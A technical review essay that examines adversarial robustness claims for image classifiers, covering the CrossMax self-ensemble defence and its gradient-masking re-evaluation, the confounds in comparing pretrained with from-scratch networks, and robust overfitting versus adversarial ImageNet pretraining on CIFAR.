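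The defence also uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to each of many layers of a ResNet152, a standard 152-layer network. When they attacked the final output, the classifiers on earlier layers were hardly affected. If an attack made the network mistake a dog for a car, most of the intermediate layers still indicated a dog. Attacks on early or middle layers also had mostly local effects. This suggested combining the layers' predictions in a vote, which they call a self-ensemble. But each of these attacks targeted a single layer. An attacker who knows about the vote will target many layers at once, and the experiment doesn't measure how much harder that is.

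CrossMax, the last part, counts the votes. Let z with indices n and c be the score that classifier n gives to class c. CrossMax calculates

$$\hat z_{n,c}=z_{n,c}-\max_{c'}z_{n,c'},\qquad \tilde z_{n,c}=\hat z_{n,c}-\max_{n'}\hat z_{n',c},\qquad y_c=\operatorname{median}_n\,\tilde z_{n,c}.$$

The first subtraction sets each classifier's top score to zero, so no classifier can dominate by giving large scores. The second sets the top score within each class to zero, so no class can win just because one classifier scored it highly. The final score for each class is the median of its adjusted scores. Self-ensembles use the second- or third-highest score instead of the median, because their early layers are less accurate than their late ones.

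In this invented example, an attacker has fooled one of three classifiers into seeing a truck:

| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Classifier 3 (fooled) | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Plain average | 3 | 2 | 6.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The plain average picks the truck and CrossMax picks the cat.

Under CrossMax, a class's score depends on whichever classifier gives the median value, and this can change as the attacker alters the picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan see this as an advantage because the attacker's target keeps changing. But it can also mask gradients, because the gradient reflects only the current median classifier, and a different one may take its place after the next step. The same property could therefore make the network harder to fool or only make its weaknesses harder to find.

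### The claimed results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with the AutoAttack version for randomized classifiers, at a bound of 8/255. Their best model, which combined three self-ensembles from separate training runs, scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. The leading adversarially trained models scored 73.71% and 42.67%. Adding a little adversarial training with a single-step attack raised Fort and Lakshminarayanan's scores to 78.13% and 51.28%. They presented the work as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop.

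Ensemble Everything Everywhere describes its models as using no extra data, although they started from ImageNet weights. This is misleading in a comparison with models trained only on CIFAR, and it hides the pretraining, whose effect the from-scratch run was meant to test. The description is accurate if "extra data" means additional images during fine-tuning, and leaderboards have their own rules about what counts.

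Fort and Lakshminarayanan define their headline adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when the attacked images go back through the network. Their results table also gives the accuracy after each of the two attacks in the suite, which is lower. The best CIFAR-10 model has 68.75% after both attacks, compared with the headline 71.88%, probably because the network draws new random noise on every pass, so an image that fooled it once may not fool it again. An attacker who can try the same image repeatedly should be able to reduce accuracy to the lower figure or below.

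### The two arms

Fort and Lakshminarayanan say they trained a model from scratch to show that their success "does not simply come from massive pretraining". They mostly used pretrained models because fine-tuning was easier and faster. The closest comparison in their results is between two single self-ensembles on CIFAR-10, both trained without adversarial training.

| | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
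|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet152 | ResNet18 |
| Starting weights | ImageNet, except first and last layers | Random |
| Batch normalisation | On | Off |
| Mixup | No | Yes |
| Learning rate | 0.000033, then 0.0000033 | 0.001, then 0.0001 |
| Epochs | 13 or 20 | 500 |
| Final weights | No averaging mentioned | Average of last three epochs |
| Training of layer classifiers | 1 epoch | 2 epochs |
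| Test images listed | 128 | 1,024 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.14% | 76.94% |
| Robust accuracy (headline) | 53.12% | 64.06% |
| Accuracy after both attacks | 43.75% | 44.53% |

The text describes ten epochs (passes through the training images) of fine-tuning followed by three at a lower learning rate, but the table's caption gives twenty. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using the statistics of the current batch of images. Mixup blends each training image with another.

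The from-scratch network's headline score is 10.9 points higher, but this doesn't show that pretraining damaged the defence, because several of the other differences could produce a gap of that size. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that mixup made the from-scratch network more robust. They say that fine-tuned networks don't need mixup, but give no score for a fine-tuned network with it. Mixup might have made the fine-tuned network more robust too.

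The learning rate is an even more likely cause of the gap. In the fine-tuning experiments in Ensemble Everything Everywhere, networks reached good clean accuracy at both high and low learning rates, but became robust only at low ones. The from-scratch run started at a rate 30 times higher than the fine-tuned one. Training length also differed, with the from-scratch network trained at least 25 times longer. Robust accuracy peaked early in fine-tuning and then fell, so the fine-tuned network's score depends on when training stopped. Each choice may have been sensible for its own network, but together they make it impossible to attribute the gap to the starting weights.

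The difference in architecture might have the opposite effect. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need more capacity, which should favour the ResNet152, although their finding concerned adversarial training, which neither of these networks had. If the ResNet152's capacity did help it, the from-scratch network would be even further ahead in a comparison with equal architectures.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan turned off batch normalisation in the from-scratch run to keep its effects separate from those of the defence. This worked for that run, but it added a difference between the two runs, because the fine-tuned network kept batch normalisation on. They report that batch normalisation had little effect on fine-tuning beyond the speed of training, but the same may not hold for training from scratch.

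The pretrained arm is only partly pretrained. A standard ImageNet network accepts three channels and the defence supplies twelve, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the first layer with a randomly initialised one. In the experiments by Raghu and colleagues, pretrained weights in that layer gave the largest gain in training speed. The comparison therefore tests only part of what ImageNet weights normally provide.

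After both attacks, the from-scratch network leads the fine-tuned one by only 0.8 points, or one image out of 128. The headline scores, measured by running the attacked images through the network again with new noise, are higher by almost 20 points for the from-scratch network and about 9 for the fine-tuned one. Nearly all of the from-scratch network's advantage therefore appears only in this second run.

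Even the number of test images is uncertain. The table lists 1,024 for the from-scratch network, but the table's caption gives 128. All three of the network's robust scores correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128 (82, 66 and 57). If the attacks had covered 1,024 images, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500. If each arm used 128 images, the headline gap is about 1.8 standard errors, too small to rule out sampling error.

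If the attack was strong enough, the from-scratch run's 64% robust accuracy shows that the defence can work without ImageNet pretraining. It doesn't show how much pretraining contributed to the other models, because measuring that requires two networks that differ only in their starting weights. Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a ResNet18 with ImageNet weights to study learning rates, but their main results include no pretrained ResNet18 self-ensemble to compare with the from-scratch one.

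The main results of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" also lack the two undefended networks needed for a two-by-two comparison. Elsewhere, the paper reports that plain ensembles of ten fine-tuned ResNet18 networks fell to about 0% at 8/255. If an undefended network trained from random weights also scores zero, this floor effect reduces the interaction between pretraining and the defence to the gap between the two defended networks, which remains confounded by the other differences between them.

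### The order of the 40, 10 and 20 points

On CIFAR-10, Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attribute about 40 points to the multi-resolution input, 10 more to the self-ensemble and 20 more to combining three self-ensembles, for a total close to 70%. They attribute none of this to pretraining, since every model in the sequence started from ImageNet weights.

These contributions depend on the order in which one adds the parts. The same results table makes it possible to reverse the last two steps:

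| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| With self-ensemble only | 53.1% | 46.3% |
| With combination of three models only | 68.0% | 47.7% |
| With both | 71.9% | 48.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the self-ensemble adds 11.7 points if it is added before the combination of three models and 3.9 if it is added after. On CIFAR-100, it adds 21.3 points before and only 0.5 after. Combining three models on CIFAR-100 similarly adds 22.7 points before the self-ensemble and 1.9 after it. Either part alone therefore provides nearly the whole gain on CIFAR-100, and the other then adds little, an interaction of about −21 points. The comparison between the two orders is approximate because the models in the third row come from the last three epochs of one run and those in the fourth from three separate runs.

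Adding the multi-resolution input at a different step would probably change how the credit is split again. In a separate test, Fort and Lakshminarayanan built self-ensembles on ordinary pretrained networks without the multi-resolution input. These kept some robust accuracy at bounds up to about 5/255, so a self-ensemble added first would probably get little or no credit at 8/255.

All of these figures come from AutoAttack, so any of them may include a false gain from gradient masking.

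### The re-evaluation

Three months after the defence appeared, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that it was not robust. In their corrected version of February 2025, robust accuracy fell from 61.8% under AutoAttack to 10.9% on CIFAR-10, the result mentioned earlier, and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. They attacked only 100 images, at the usual bound of 8/255, but the 51-point drop on CIFAR-10 is about nine times its standard error. The CIFAR-10 starting point is below 72% because they didn't attack the combination of three self-ensembles.

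To find out why AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness, they also plotted how the loss around test images changed with the pixel values. The loss surface was rough, so its local slope was a poor guide to where the adversarial examples lay.

They then ran a unit test for attacks, which slightly modifies the network so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the bound, and then runs the attack. A sound attack should succeed almost every time, but this one passed only 60% of the tests. In each failure, the attack missed an adversarial example that existed, which an ordinary evaluation would have counted as robustness.

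The original paper gave two arguments against gradient masking. The first was that attacks on the model produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise, so the gradients seemed meaningful. The re-evaluation shows that such gradients can still misdirect an attack. The second was an ablation of CrossMax on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. Replacing the second-highest score with a plain average lowered robust accuracy from 57.81% to 39.06%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that masking would have caused a more severe loss. But the simplified model still had both subtractions, as well as the random noise and the stacked copies, and any of these could mask gradients on its own.

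#### The bug in the first attack

The first version of the re-evaluation reported robust accuracy near zero, partly because of a bug. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and kept each round's changes within 8/255. But each round measured those changes from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so they could add up. After n rounds, the total change could reach

$$\|x^{(n)}-x\|_\infty \le \frac{8n}{255},$$

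or 160/255 after 20 rounds. That is enough to bury a picture in noise.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes how he found the bug before a conference in December 2024. When he re-ran the attack, the changes reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The re-evaluation's first and senior authors acknowledged the mistake within days. A simple check that no value in the final images differed from the original by more than the bound would have caught it. The corrected attack still removed most of the defence's measured robustness.

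Fort argues that the defence still provides meaningful robustness. The re-evaluation had used a public demonstration model, whereas he attacked a stronger version that combined predictions from 54 layers. With the changes properly limited, he measured a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. This is well above zero, but it badly weakens the original claim because it is less than half of what AutoAttack had suggested and well below the 42.67% of the adversarially trained leader that the defence had supposedly beaten. It is also an upper estimate, and it comes from the defence's inventor.

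He also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes to choose from. The audience mostly agreed with the model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. If this were common, robust accuracy at 8/255 would be too strict a measure for small pictures. But two chosen pictures and a short list of answers are weak evidence, and they can't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from such cases.

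### Telling robustness from masking

The usual ablation of CrossMax replaces it with a plain average and attacks both models. If accuracy under attack falls without CrossMax, CrossMax may have provided real robustness or only masked gradients, and repeating the ablation with more images or seeds can't distinguish between the two.

A transfer test can often show whether CrossMax masks gradients. Researchers attack the simplified model, whose gradients should be more useful, and then test the full defence on the resulting images. If those images fool the full defence much more often than a direct attack does, CrossMax was masking gradients. The images lie within the bound, so they are adversarial examples that the direct attack missed. Zhang and colleagues tested the self-ensemble this way, by attacking a copy without CrossMax.

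*Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, an undated public program, tests CrossMax on an ensemble of ten separate networks, without the stacked copies or the intermediate predictions. It runs PGD against the CrossMax ensemble and against a plain ensemble of the same ten networks, then tests both ensembles on both sets of adversarial images.

| Images made by attacking | Accuracy of CrossMax ensemble | Accuracy of plain ensemble |
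|---|---|---|
| CrossMax ensemble | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| Plain ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

CrossMax added no measurable robustness here, since the ensembles with and without it score practically the same on images made against the plain ensemble. An ordinary ablation would compare each ensemble under its own attack, 77.8% with CrossMax and 2.4% without, which would make CrossMax appear to add about 75 points. The top row shows that the direct attack on the CrossMax ensemble failed badly, because its images couldn't fool even the plain ensemble, which has no defence.

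PGD is weaker than the attacks in AutoAttack, so the direct attack exaggerates the problem. According to the program's description, the original paper's CrossMax ensemble scored about 17%, and the stronger attack may have partly overcome the masking. In Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ablation of this kind of ensemble at 4/255, the complete CrossMax method scored 22% and a version without the two subtractions scored 4%. The transfer result makes it doubtful that this 18-point difference reflects real robustness.

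A transfer test is more convincing when it breaks a defence than when it fails to break it. If the transferred images don't fool the full model, the component may help, or the full model may have different adversarial examples that neither attack can find. The simplified model may also mask gradients, for example through random noise that remains in both versions. Researchers should count an image as robust only if both the direct and the transferred attack fail on it, and then try to strengthen both attacks.

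The transfer test works best when the two models share their weights and differ only in the component under study, such as when an average replaces CrossMax in one of them. It is less useful for comparing a pretrained network with one trained from scratch, because the two have learned different features and an attack may fail to transfer even if both are easy to fool directly. In a two-by-two comparison, each defended network therefore needs a transfer test against its own simplified copy.

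### The from-scratch network after the re-evaluation

Zhang and colleagues attacked only ResNet152 models with ImageNet weights, and Fort's reply also used a ResNet152. Neither tested the from-scratch ResNet18, so its 64% robust accuracy comes only from the original evaluation. The ResNet18 uses the same CrossMax voting and random noise, both of which can mask gradients whatever the starting weights, so its true robust accuracy is probably much lower.

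The from-scratch run may have ruled out pretraining as the source of the high scores, as intended. But a network trained from random weights would also score high if the defence masks gradients, so the run alone can't distinguish real robustness from a measurement error. Even a perfectly matched pair of networks would have had this problem, because gradient masking would have inflated both scores.

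The re-evaluation also can't show how much pretraining contributes. A stronger attack gives more accurate scores, but it doesn't remove the confounds when the networks aren't matched. If such an attack lowered the from-scratch network to 5%, the pretrained model's remaining 11% might be partly due to ImageNet, the larger architecture, or any of the other differences between the two.

In the January 2025 master's thesis *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary independently replicated the defence, first rebuilding it from the paper and then switching to the official code when it was released. The code included training steps that the paper doesn't mention, such as randomly shuffling the resolutions in the stack, so someone building a matching from-scratch control from the paper alone would have missed them. The code's settings also used six epochs of fine-tuning, whereas the paper gives figures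 of 13 and 20.

Jabary tested all eight combinations of three training steps: random noise, shuffling and light adversarial training. Shuffling alone reduced robustness, but combining all three steps gave the best results. A researcher who added one step at a time might have discarded shuffling as harmful. Jabary concludes that the self-ensemble can't provide "zero-cost robustness" without adversarial training, which contradicts the main advantage claimed in the original paper. He warns that the final evaluation covered only CIFAR-10, because the model needed GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory.

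These experiments also used ImageNet weights, so they don't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the defence. The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. It needs two ResNet18 self-ensembles, one starting from ImageNet weights and one from random weights, with the same batch normalisation and mixup settings and equal tuning effort. Researchers would then attack each one directly, and also with images made against a copy that replaces CrossMax with a plain average.

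## Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet and its from-scratch baseline

Unlike Fort and Lakshminarayanan, who added a new defence to ordinary pretrained weights, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) used an ordinary defence and changed the pretraining. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, they adversarially trained a network on ImageNet, continued on CIFAR-10, and measured a robust accuracy 11.6 points above that of plain adversarial training from random weights. A year later, Rice and colleagues found that stopping adversarial training at the right moment could produce most of a gain that size without pretraining.

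### The experiment

Kaiming He and colleagues had just argued that networks trained from random weights catch up with pretrained ones if they train for long enough. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for clean accuracy but expected robustness to be different. Adversarially trained networks of the time resisted attacks on all their training images but on fewer than half of the test images, which suggested that they had too little training data. Images from another task might make up for the shortage.

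They pretrained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels (WRN-28-10) on Downsampled ImageNet, which has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet but shrinks the images to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Adversarial training ran for 100 epochs against a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 8/255, and the learning rate started at 0.1 and followed a cosine decay. For fine-tuning, they continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for only five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, updating all the weights. They then attacked the test images with 20 steps of PGD.

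| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training from scratch | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100, and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.2. The table omits one of the four cells of a two-by-two comparison, a network with adversarial pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Davchev and colleagues measured 0% robust accuracy for such a network after full fine-tuning. If the same happened here, the floor effect would make the interaction equal to the whole 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10.

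The CIFAR-10 baseline probably came from another paper. Its scores, 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust, are identical to those Mądry and colleagues published for their widened ResNet, trained against a seven-step attack. If Hendrycks and colleagues quoted these scores, the two defended CIFAR-10 networks differ in architecture, training attack and schedule as well as starting weights. Mądry and colleagues had no CIFAR-100 results, so the CIFAR-100 baseline was presumably a new run with the 100-epoch recipe.

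### Checks on the pretraining

ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, birds and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so pretraining might help only because it gives the network more examples of its target classes. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 related classes from ImageNet, then pretrained and fine-tuned a smaller network, WRN-40-2. Its robust accuracy was 1.04 points lower than when the same network was pretrained on all 1,000 classes. Removing the classes also removed about 15% of the images, which may explain part of the drop. If we treat the two scores as independent, the difference is only about 1.5 standard errors.

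Overlapping classes therefore seem to matter little. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the increase in robustness to training on more natural images. But they give no from-scratch score for the smaller network, so we don't know how much it gained from pretraining, or what share of that gain the 1.04 points represent.

Freezing the pretrained network and adversarially training only its last layer gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the from-scratch baselines. In the CIFAR-10 version, the last layer has only about 6,400 of the network's roughly 36 million weights, and the rest of the network had never been trained on CIFAR images. This result is the paper's best evidence that robust features can transfer between datasets. Fine-tuning all the weights added 10.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 on CIFAR-100.

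The type of pretraining also mattered. Neither pretraining without attacks nor pretraining with targeted attacks gave substantial robustness. Targeted attacks, which earlier work on ImageNet had favoured, push the network towards one particular wrong class. These results suggest that the gain came from robust features and that ordinary ImageNet features weren't enough. But Hendrycks and colleagues give no scores for these variants, and five epochs at a low learning rate may be too little to make an ordinary network robust. Davchev and colleagues did gain 3.1 points from standard pretraining when they fine-tuned all the weights adversarially.

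The pretrained network's advantage over the baseline isn't explained by a weak attack. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside researcher, Marius Mosbach, then attacked 1,000 of the test images with 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, and robust accuracy fell to 52.9%. That is still 7.1 points above the baseline's robust accuracy under the much weaker 20-step attack. These checks did not cover when the baseline had stopped training.

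### Robust overfitting

Researchers usually train to the end of the schedule and keep the final weights, because in ordinary training more epochs rarely do much harm. In adversarial training, this habit produces less robust networks because of robust overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 run mentioned earlier, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error, the percentage of test images that the network gets wrong under attack, reached its low of 43.2% just after the first learning-rate cut. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end, even though the error on attacked training images kept falling. On CIFAR-100, with a smaller ResNet-18, robust test error rose from 71.9% to 78.6%.

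| | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 robust accuracy | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The final scores are averages over the last five epochs. Both experiments used a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation (2026)* examined which test images a network loses in this way. It compared the best and last checkpoints of ResNet-18 networks and selected the images that only the best checkpoint classified correctly under attack. The last checkpoint still classified the unaltered images correctly. According to the paper, the network keeps the features that identify the class but also memorises noise in its training images. This distorts the boundary between classes, so a small change is enough to push a test image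 across it.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the loss of robust accuracy late in training. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, clean error improved slightly between the best checkpoint and the end, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Stopping early therefore produces much higher robust accuracy at nearly equal clean accuracy, which undermines one of the arguments for pretraining, because Hendrycks and colleagues took that combination as a sign that pretraining has a special effect on robustness. Early stopping raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5, while pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2.

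The two fine-tuning settings also make robust overfitting less likely in the pretrained network. It was fine-tuned for only five epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, whereas Rice and colleagues trained their networks at that rate for the last 50 epochs. The short fine-tuning may therefore have acted as unintended early stopping.

A network with adversarially pretrained weights can still lose robustness as training continues. When Rice and colleagues continued training a released robust ImageNet network on ImageNet, its robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7% and then rose to an average of 85.5%. This rise was far larger than the noise in the ImageNet scores. A CIFAR network with pretrained weights might also have deteriorated if fine-tuning had lasted 100 epochs.

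The cosine schedule would not necessarily have prevented the baseline from overfitting either. Rice and colleagues tried cosine, linear and other gradual schedules, and with most of them, robust accuracy peaked well before the end of training. But their cosine run lasted 200 epochs, twice as long as Hendrycks and colleagues' recipe, so the CIFAR-100 baseline may have overfitted less.

The problem remains in current methods. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training (2026)* found large drops between the best and last checkpoints in several runs with Muon, a newer algorithm for updating a network's weights. It recommends choosing the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on validation images, rather than the one with the best clean accuracy or the one from the last epoch.

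### How much of the gain survives

The losses from robust overfitting, 8.2 and 6.7 points, are a little over 70% of the 11.6 and 9.2 points credited to pretraining. We can't simply subtract one from the other, because the CIFAR-100 networks differ in size, the test attacks have different numbers of steps, and the CIFAR-10 baseline probably came from Mądry and colleagues. But ordering the CIFAR-10 scores shows where the gain might have come from.

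| CIFAR-10 network | Starting weights | Test attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Random | 20-step PGD | 45.8% |
| Rice and colleagues, end of training | Random | 10-step PGD | 48.6% |
| Rice and colleagues, best checkpoint | Random | 10-step PGD | 56.8% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Adversarial ImageNet pretraining | 20-step PGD | 57.4% |

Of the 11.6-point gap between the first row and the last, 2.8 points are the difference between two from-scratch runs of much the same method, 8.2 come from the choice of checkpoint, and the remaining 0.6 come from pretraining. That 0.6-point advantage depends on the attack. When Rice and colleagues tested their best checkpoint with the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, which was slightly weaker than their own, the checkpoint scored 57.7%, marginally above the pretrained network.

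AutoAttack gives a fairer comparison because it attacks every network the same way. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) lists scores for the CIFAR-10 networks released by both groups, and Croce and Hein also tested a network released by Mądry and colleagues.

| Released CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
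| Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 58% | 53.42% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 87.11% | 57.4% | 54.92% |

With Mądry and colleagues' network as the baseline, the pretrained network leads by 10.9 points, nearly as much as in the original paper, so the stronger attack alone hardly changes the gain. Against the early-stopped network, the lead is 1.5 points, about 14% as large. A 1.5-point lead is roughly two standard errors of the difference between two independent scores on 10,000 images, and each score comes from a single trained network.

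This comparison is somewhat unfair to pretraining because the early-stopped network is larger. Croce and colleagues list it as WRN-34-20, which is deeper than the pretrained WRN-28-10 and twice as wide. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, doubling the width from 10 to 20 improved the best robust accuracy by 1.4 points. If AutoAttack scores changed by the same amount, an early-stopped network of the smaller width would reach about 52%, and the pretrained network would lead by about 3 points, or a quarter of the original gap. The pretrained network also has 1.8 points more clean accuracy than the larger early-stopped one. Pretraining probably helped on CIFAR-10, but by much less than 11.6 points.

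Both models are now mainly of historical interest. The best WRN-28-10 that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 scores 67.73% against AutoAttack, almost 13 points higher than the pretrained model, which has the same architecture.

#### The CIFAR-100 checkpoint

On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, the pretrained network scores 28.42% and Rice and colleagues' network scores 18.95%. This 9.5-point gap is weak evidence that pretraining kept its whole advantage, because the second network is a much smaller ResNet-18 and its released weights are probably from the end of training.

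Croce and Hein's separate results for each attack in the suite support this. Under their improved version of PGD with the usual loss, Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 57.0%, close to the 58% they had reported. Their CIFAR-100 network scored 20.57%, far below the reported 28.1% but close to the 21.4% they measured at the end of training. Its clean error of 46.2% is also closer to that of the final weights (45.9%) than to that of the best checkpoint (47.3%). The leaderboard therefore appears to compare a pretrained network with an overfitted one, as the original paper may have done.

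The reported PGD scores are 33.5% with pretraining and 28.1% at the best from-scratch checkpoint, a gap of 5.4 points. Some of this gap must come from network size. Rice and colleagues estimate that a Wide ResNet has about 3.5 points less robust error than a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. If the difference is similar on CIFAR-100, pretraining would still lead by about two points, but that estimate is much less certain than the one for CIFAR-10.

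### The missing run

The original comparison needed a control: a WRN-28-10 trained from random weights with the same ten-step attack and stopped at its best validation checkpoint. To find that checkpoint, researchers set aside some training images, attack them after every epoch, and save the weights whenever robust accuracy on them reaches a new high. They should choose the pretrained network's checkpoint the same way, training it past its own peak in robust accuracy, because five epochs may have been too few or too many.

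Choosing the checkpoint on held-out training images instead of test images raises robust test error very little. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for a ResNet-18 and reached a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% when they chose the checkpoint on the test images. With 1,000 images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but comparisons between checkpoints are more precise because they are scored on the same images.

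This kind of selection is easy to add to an ordinary experiment. *Does simple trump complex? (2025)* compares defences on CIFAR-10 and selects its checkpoints with 1,024 validation images attacked by 20-step PGD. It also tunes each model's settings separately.

Early stopping also changes the comparison of training times. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that pretraining could save much of the time adversarial training takes, since fine-tuning lasted only five epochs. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training (2025)* counts the training time of its from-scratch networks only up to their best epoch, but includes all ten epochs of fine-tuning. Under this rule, Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run would count as about 100 epochs. Pretraining still saves a great deal of time if robust weights can be downloaded, but not if they have to be produced first,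 because a single pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million images uses as many training examples as 25 epochs of CIFAR-10.

If the early-stopped network matched the pretrained one, pretraining could still be a convenient way to avoid overfitting, but it would add no robustness beyond what early stopping with a validation set could provide. If a gap remained, it could come from the extra images or from something else about pretraining. Testing a network pretrained on the CIFAR images alone would help distinguish these explanations.

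Experiments by Rice and colleagues give some reason to expect a gap. They tried several other remedies for overfitting, including stronger penalties on large weights and mixup, but only training on 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, improved much on early stopping. Together with early stopping, the extra images reduced a ResNet-18's robust error to 40.2%, 6.5 points lower than early stopping alone. Robust error fluctuated by almost ten points between epochs in that run, so picking the best epoch probably overstates the improvement. Even so, the result suggests that more images can provide a benefit that early stopping can't. The extra images came from a collection much closer to CIFAR-10 than ImageNet is, so ImageNet may help less.

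### The case for testing defences with pretraining

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue more broadly that researchers should evaluate new robustness methods on pretrained networks, because practitioners commonly use such networks and some methods combine badly with them. A method that looks good when trained from random weights could therefore be useless or harmful in practice. This recommendation doesn't depend on the size of their gain.

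Their evidence comes from a different problem, training on wrong labels. They replaced a share of the CIFAR training labels with random incorrect ones and tested methods that compensate for the errors. Forward Correction estimates how often examples of each class are labelled as another class and adjusts the loss accordingly. Gold Loss Correction (GLC) does something similar using a small set of trusted labels. The scores below summarise test error over 11 levels of corruption, from none to complete, so lower is better.

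| Dataset and starting weights | No correction | Forward Correction | GLC, 5% trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 28.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 15.9 | 15.7 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100, random | 55.4 | 52.6 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 39.1 | 42.8 | 33.7 |

On CIFAR-100, Forward Correction reduces the error by 2.8 points when training starts from random weights but increases it by 3.7 points when training starts from pretrained weights. On CIFAR-10, pretraining shrinks its benefit from 3.2 points to 0.2. Someone who tested it only from random weights would recommend it to users with pretrained weights, who would do about as well or better without it. GLC helps in every case, so the problem is specific to Forward Correction.

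Some of the harm from Forward Correction could come from the learning rate. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.001 without correction and at 0.01 with it, because they found that the correction methods needed the higher rate. GLC also used the higher rate and still helped, so any harm from the rate was too small to cancel GLC's benefit.

Training length is another confound. The networks with random weights trained for 100 epochs and the pretrained ones for 10. Hendrycks and colleagues show that long training on wrong labels makes a network memorise them, and they suggest pretraining as a remedy partly because fine-tuning can be short. They therefore recognised that shorter training could be part of the benefit when labels are wrong, but they didn't include an early-stopped baseline here either.

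The only adversarial defence they tested was adversarial training, which worked well with pretraining. Their warning about other defences is therefore a reasonable extrapolation from experiments with wrong labels to adversarial attacks. For example, a defence that mainly prevents robust overfitting may add little to a pretrained network that needs only five epochs of fine-tuning, and an experiment that starts from random weights would not show this.

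If defences were tested only with pretrained weights, research groups would use different weights, and a better score could come from the weights instead of the defence. Short fine-tuning can also hide faults that appear in longer training. Rice and colleagues identified robust overfitting mostly in long runs from random weights, and researchers who had only fine-tuned for five epochs might have missed it.

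## Pretraining on the target images alone: separating initialisation from extra data

Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet gives a network both a new starting point and more than a million extra images, and either could improve robustness. In their main experiments, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020, *Adversarial Robustness*) removed the extra images by pretraining and fine-tuning on the same CIFAR-10 training images, and robust accuracy still rose by up to 3.83 points. But when they fine-tuned all the weights adversarially, adversarial pretraining did no better overall than standard pretraining. The baseline trained from random weights was also weak.

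### Three tasks without labels

Chen and colleagues pretrained on self-supervised tasks, whose answers come from the images themselves, rather than on CIFAR-10's labels, which would simply have started the target task early. In Selfie, the network is given a picture with some patches hidden and selects the patch that belongs in each gap. In the rotation task, it predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the jigsaw task, it predicts the order in which a picture's patches have been rearranged. The adversarial versions train on images altered to make the network fail at the pretraining task.

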